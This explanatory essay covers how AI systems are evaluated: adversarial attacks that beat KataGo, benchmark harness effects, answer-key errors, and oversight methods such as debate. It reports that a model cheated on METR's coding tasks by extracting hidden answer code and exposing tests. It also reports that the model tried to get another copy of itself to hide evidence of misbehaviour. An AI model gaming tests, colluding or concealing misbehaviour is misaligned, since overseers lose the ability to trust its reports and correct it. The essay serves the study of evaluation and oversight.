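The attacker scores 97.3 per cent against KataGo, but it is not good at Go, and amateurs can beat it. The rating formula for chess players can't describe this result because it treats strength as a single number, so anyone who beats a strong player should beat a weaker one more easily. By that formula, the attacker is about 620 points stronger than KataGo and should almost never lose to an amateur.

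Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the plan by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine stones would beat practically anyone. According to the website, the plan is simple enough for an amateur to repeat. Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because these players only had to predict one kind of mistake and could not predict KataGo's moves in general.

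### Three attempted defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo took only 32 search steps per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games in which KataGo took 4,096 steps per move, again by capturing a ring.

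Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. For the first, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained a new opponent to attack each defended program.

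| Defence | KataGo's search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none withstood a new attacker. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Another attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81 per cent of games at 512 steps but 4 per cent at 4,096. The newest network in these experiments is from May 2024, so the win rates don't measure how well KataGo resists attacks now.

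After nine rounds, the defended program could beat nearly every attacker it had trained against. Anyone who tested it only against those attackers would have concluded that the problem was solved.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type of network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large rings. This explanation was reasonable and implied that a different type of network might avoid the mistake, but the vision transformer's losses are evidence against it. Wang and colleagues had also compared KataGo's internal activity in a ring position with its activity in a position that differed by one stone and had no ring. A few parts of one layer reacted very differently. This may eventually help someone explain the mistake, but the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the attacker had already found the weakness.

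### Typical games and all games

An average over typical games says little about the worst one. If p(x) is how often situation x comes up and s(x) is how well the program does in it, then

typical performance = Σ p(x) · s(x)

worst performance = the smallest s(x)

Suppose a losing ring came up in one ordinary game in a million. Someone who watched 10,000 ordinary games would have a 99 per cent chance of never seeing one, but an opponent who knows the trick can bring it about in most games. This changes p(x) but not KataGo. KataGo's self-play had the same gap as the spectator's sample, because neither side was trying to set up rings.

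A forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, concludes from such games that KataGo doesn't deserve the word "superhuman". Whether it does depends on the conditions, because KataGo is far better than the best people against opponents who try to play good Go, but not better than they are at withstanding an opponent who is free to look for a weakness. The discussion there raises the question of whether KataGo has one or two bugs or a huge field of similar errors, and the later experiments suggest something in between. Nearly every reliable attack captured a ring, so the errors have a common theme, but training on some rings did not protect KataGo from others that look much the same to a person. One attacker that did not capture a ring beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 steps by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

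A system's average performance matters most to someone who will use it many times and can tolerate an occasional failure, such as a company that buys a program to suggest Go moves to students. Its worst-case performance matters if a single failure would be very harmful or if somebody gains by causing one.

### One model with scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

With language models, people often disagree about the result itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same private games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

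The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each turn of the game to the model and determines what the model retains from earlier turns. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
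|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered far more than effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same kind of effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had printed the comparison too. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

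Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. People who play the games can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, which is a reason to let a model do the same. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies so that every model works under the same conditions.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Astra therefore did better than a typical successful player, but it would have to be tested against the best players to show that it surpasses them. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and notes that the games are much tidier than the real world.

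### When a model cheats on the test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to express their ability as a length of time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that the horizon isn't how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

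In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
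| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if METR discards those attempts. The time horizon is then below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours otherwise. How far above depends on the model's results on even longer tasks, of which METR has few.

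METR considers none of its three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had tried. Counting it as success overrates the model for anyone who wants working software, because a customer's task doesn't come with answers to read. METR thinks Sol is not far beyond other leading models, but bases this on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post, though it says this didn't change its conclusions.

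METR could give three figures only because it had looked at how the model got its results. An automatic checker would have recorded the successful cheats as solved tasks.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, corrected or removed 42 per cent of them because of errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338 in the set. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors.

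Expert mathematicians had reviewed the problems before publication. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. Later, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and assumed a rate of 10 per cent to be cautious. The true extent emerged only in May 2026, when an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then went through the set before Epoch AI released the corrections. People had therefore been measuring AI against an answer key that they couldn't reliably check without AI's help.

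Wrong keys do most damage near the top of the scale. Take 100 problems, 40 of which have a wrong answer in the key, roughly the proportion in Tier 4. System A solves 99 per cent of the problems and system B solves 90 per cent. If their mistakes are spread evenly and a correct answer never matches a wrong key, the scores are

A: 60 × 0.99 = 59.4

B: 60 × 0.90 = 54.0

B actually makes ten times as many mistakes as A. Scored against the answer key, A fails on 40.6 per cent of the problems and B on 46 per cent, so they look almost equally fallible. On a test of 43 problems, that gap would be about two problems, which could easily be luck. Both also seem to have much room to improve, although A already solves nearly all the problems.

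Errors in the answer key can even reverse the order. Suppose B's ten mistakes are all on problems where the key is wrong, and B gives the same wrong answer as the key each time. B then scores 60 + 10 = 70 and beats A. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the real corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly the same, so nothing that drastic seems to have happened there. However, errors in the key had caused part of the systems' distance from a perfect score.

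### Research that nobody has an answer key for

A new research paper has no answer key to check it against. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, supplied by the researchers who wrote them. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers to write a paper on each question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. The researchers who had supplied the questions graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

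They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had debugged the machines, run hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' initial ideas also resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and never started over, although they had more than half their model budget left. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which the author Viet Nguyen called a "'proof by example' fallacy". When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found much the same faults.

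The judges had worked on the same question for months, so their judgment is stronger evidence than an ordinary conference decision. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A company could also submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the acceptances. But the judges here assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own approach. Both models also predate GPT-6 Astra.

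AI reviewers also read the drafts. The agents' own reviewing program never accepted one and noticed many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later named, though it listed them as minor. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, but explain that their data can't establish this because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing the idea would require giving the same reviewers some good papers. One of the outside reviewing tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

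Mathematicians grading AI proofs also have to decide how strict to be. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who met at Harvard for two days to grade such proofs. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, and some proofs were borderline.

### Judging answers that the judge could not produce

The authors in Kirgis's study knew more about their questions than the agents did. If a system knows more than its judges, they can still look for contradictions. Suppose a chess program gives White an 80 per cent chance of winning, but only 50 per cent after someone swaps the left and right sides of the board. If neither player can castle, the two positions are equivalent. Let t be the true chance and a and b the two answers. Then

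|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ |a − b|

The answers differ by 30 points, so at least one is wrong by 15 points or more. A judge can know this without any idea of the true value, t.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tried such consistency checks in 2023. A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then get worse again, which a record can't do. An AI making bail decisions released one defendant only after the researchers added a crime to his criminal history. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies the idea to language models that evaluate chess positions.

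Contradictory answers prove that a system has made an error, but a system can also be consistently wrong. A program that gave every position a 50 per cent chance of winning would pass the mirror test. KataGo might pass it too, because it could misjudge a ring in the same way on either side of the board. Comparing KataGo's forecasts with its results would have exposed the error. A player that gives itself a 99 per cent chance of winning should lose about one such game in 100, but KataGo lost nearly all of them against the attacker. Counting those losses takes no knowledge of Go, but somebody has to find the attacker first.

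In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose one system claims to know the sum of about a million numbers (2²⁰ of them), too many for the judge to add, and the other disputes it. The first system must state the sum of each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, so the opponent picks that half and the first system has to divide it again. After 20 rounds, a single number is left and the judge looks it up, having done 20 additions instead of about a million.

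The procedure works because the claim splits into parts that the judge can check, and the opponent can find the wrong part. Many arguments don't split so neatly. A dishonest system might also produce an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it.

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. When the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, which is closer to the situation of people judging a superhuman system, debate was not clearly better than letting the judge answer alone. In 2025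 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of a system 400 rating points stronger than its overseer would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in three other games, one of which involved finding a flaw hidden in code. These figures come from games between language models and may not apply to people.

### What a judge has to understand

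People can count a chess program's wins without understanding the program, but someone has to understand the test. Epoch AI's reviewers needed to know mathematics to see that an answer in the key was wrong, and METR's staff had to know what counts as solving a programming task to call something cheating.

When there is no answer key, a judge needs to understand the task but often doesn't need to know how the system works. An amateur who knows how to surround a group of stones can see that KataGo is about to lose its ring without knowing how its network works. The authors who rejected the agents' papers didn't need to look at the weights of Claude Opus 4.8 to see that the experiments were too small.

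Understanding the system itself matters when it may behave differently in tests than elsewhere. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour had been easy to notice. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned not to get caught.

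Suppose a well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour would both pass every test. For someone who sees a model pass,

odds that it is well-behaved afterwards = odds before × (1 / 1)

so passing provides no evidence either way, however many tests there are. Only something that would differ between the two models can help. METR thinks that tests before release can't settle the matter and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems. It did have access to Sol's unedited written reasoning. It also credits OpenAI with not training the model on what that reasoning contains, since such training could teach a model to keep its intentions out of it.
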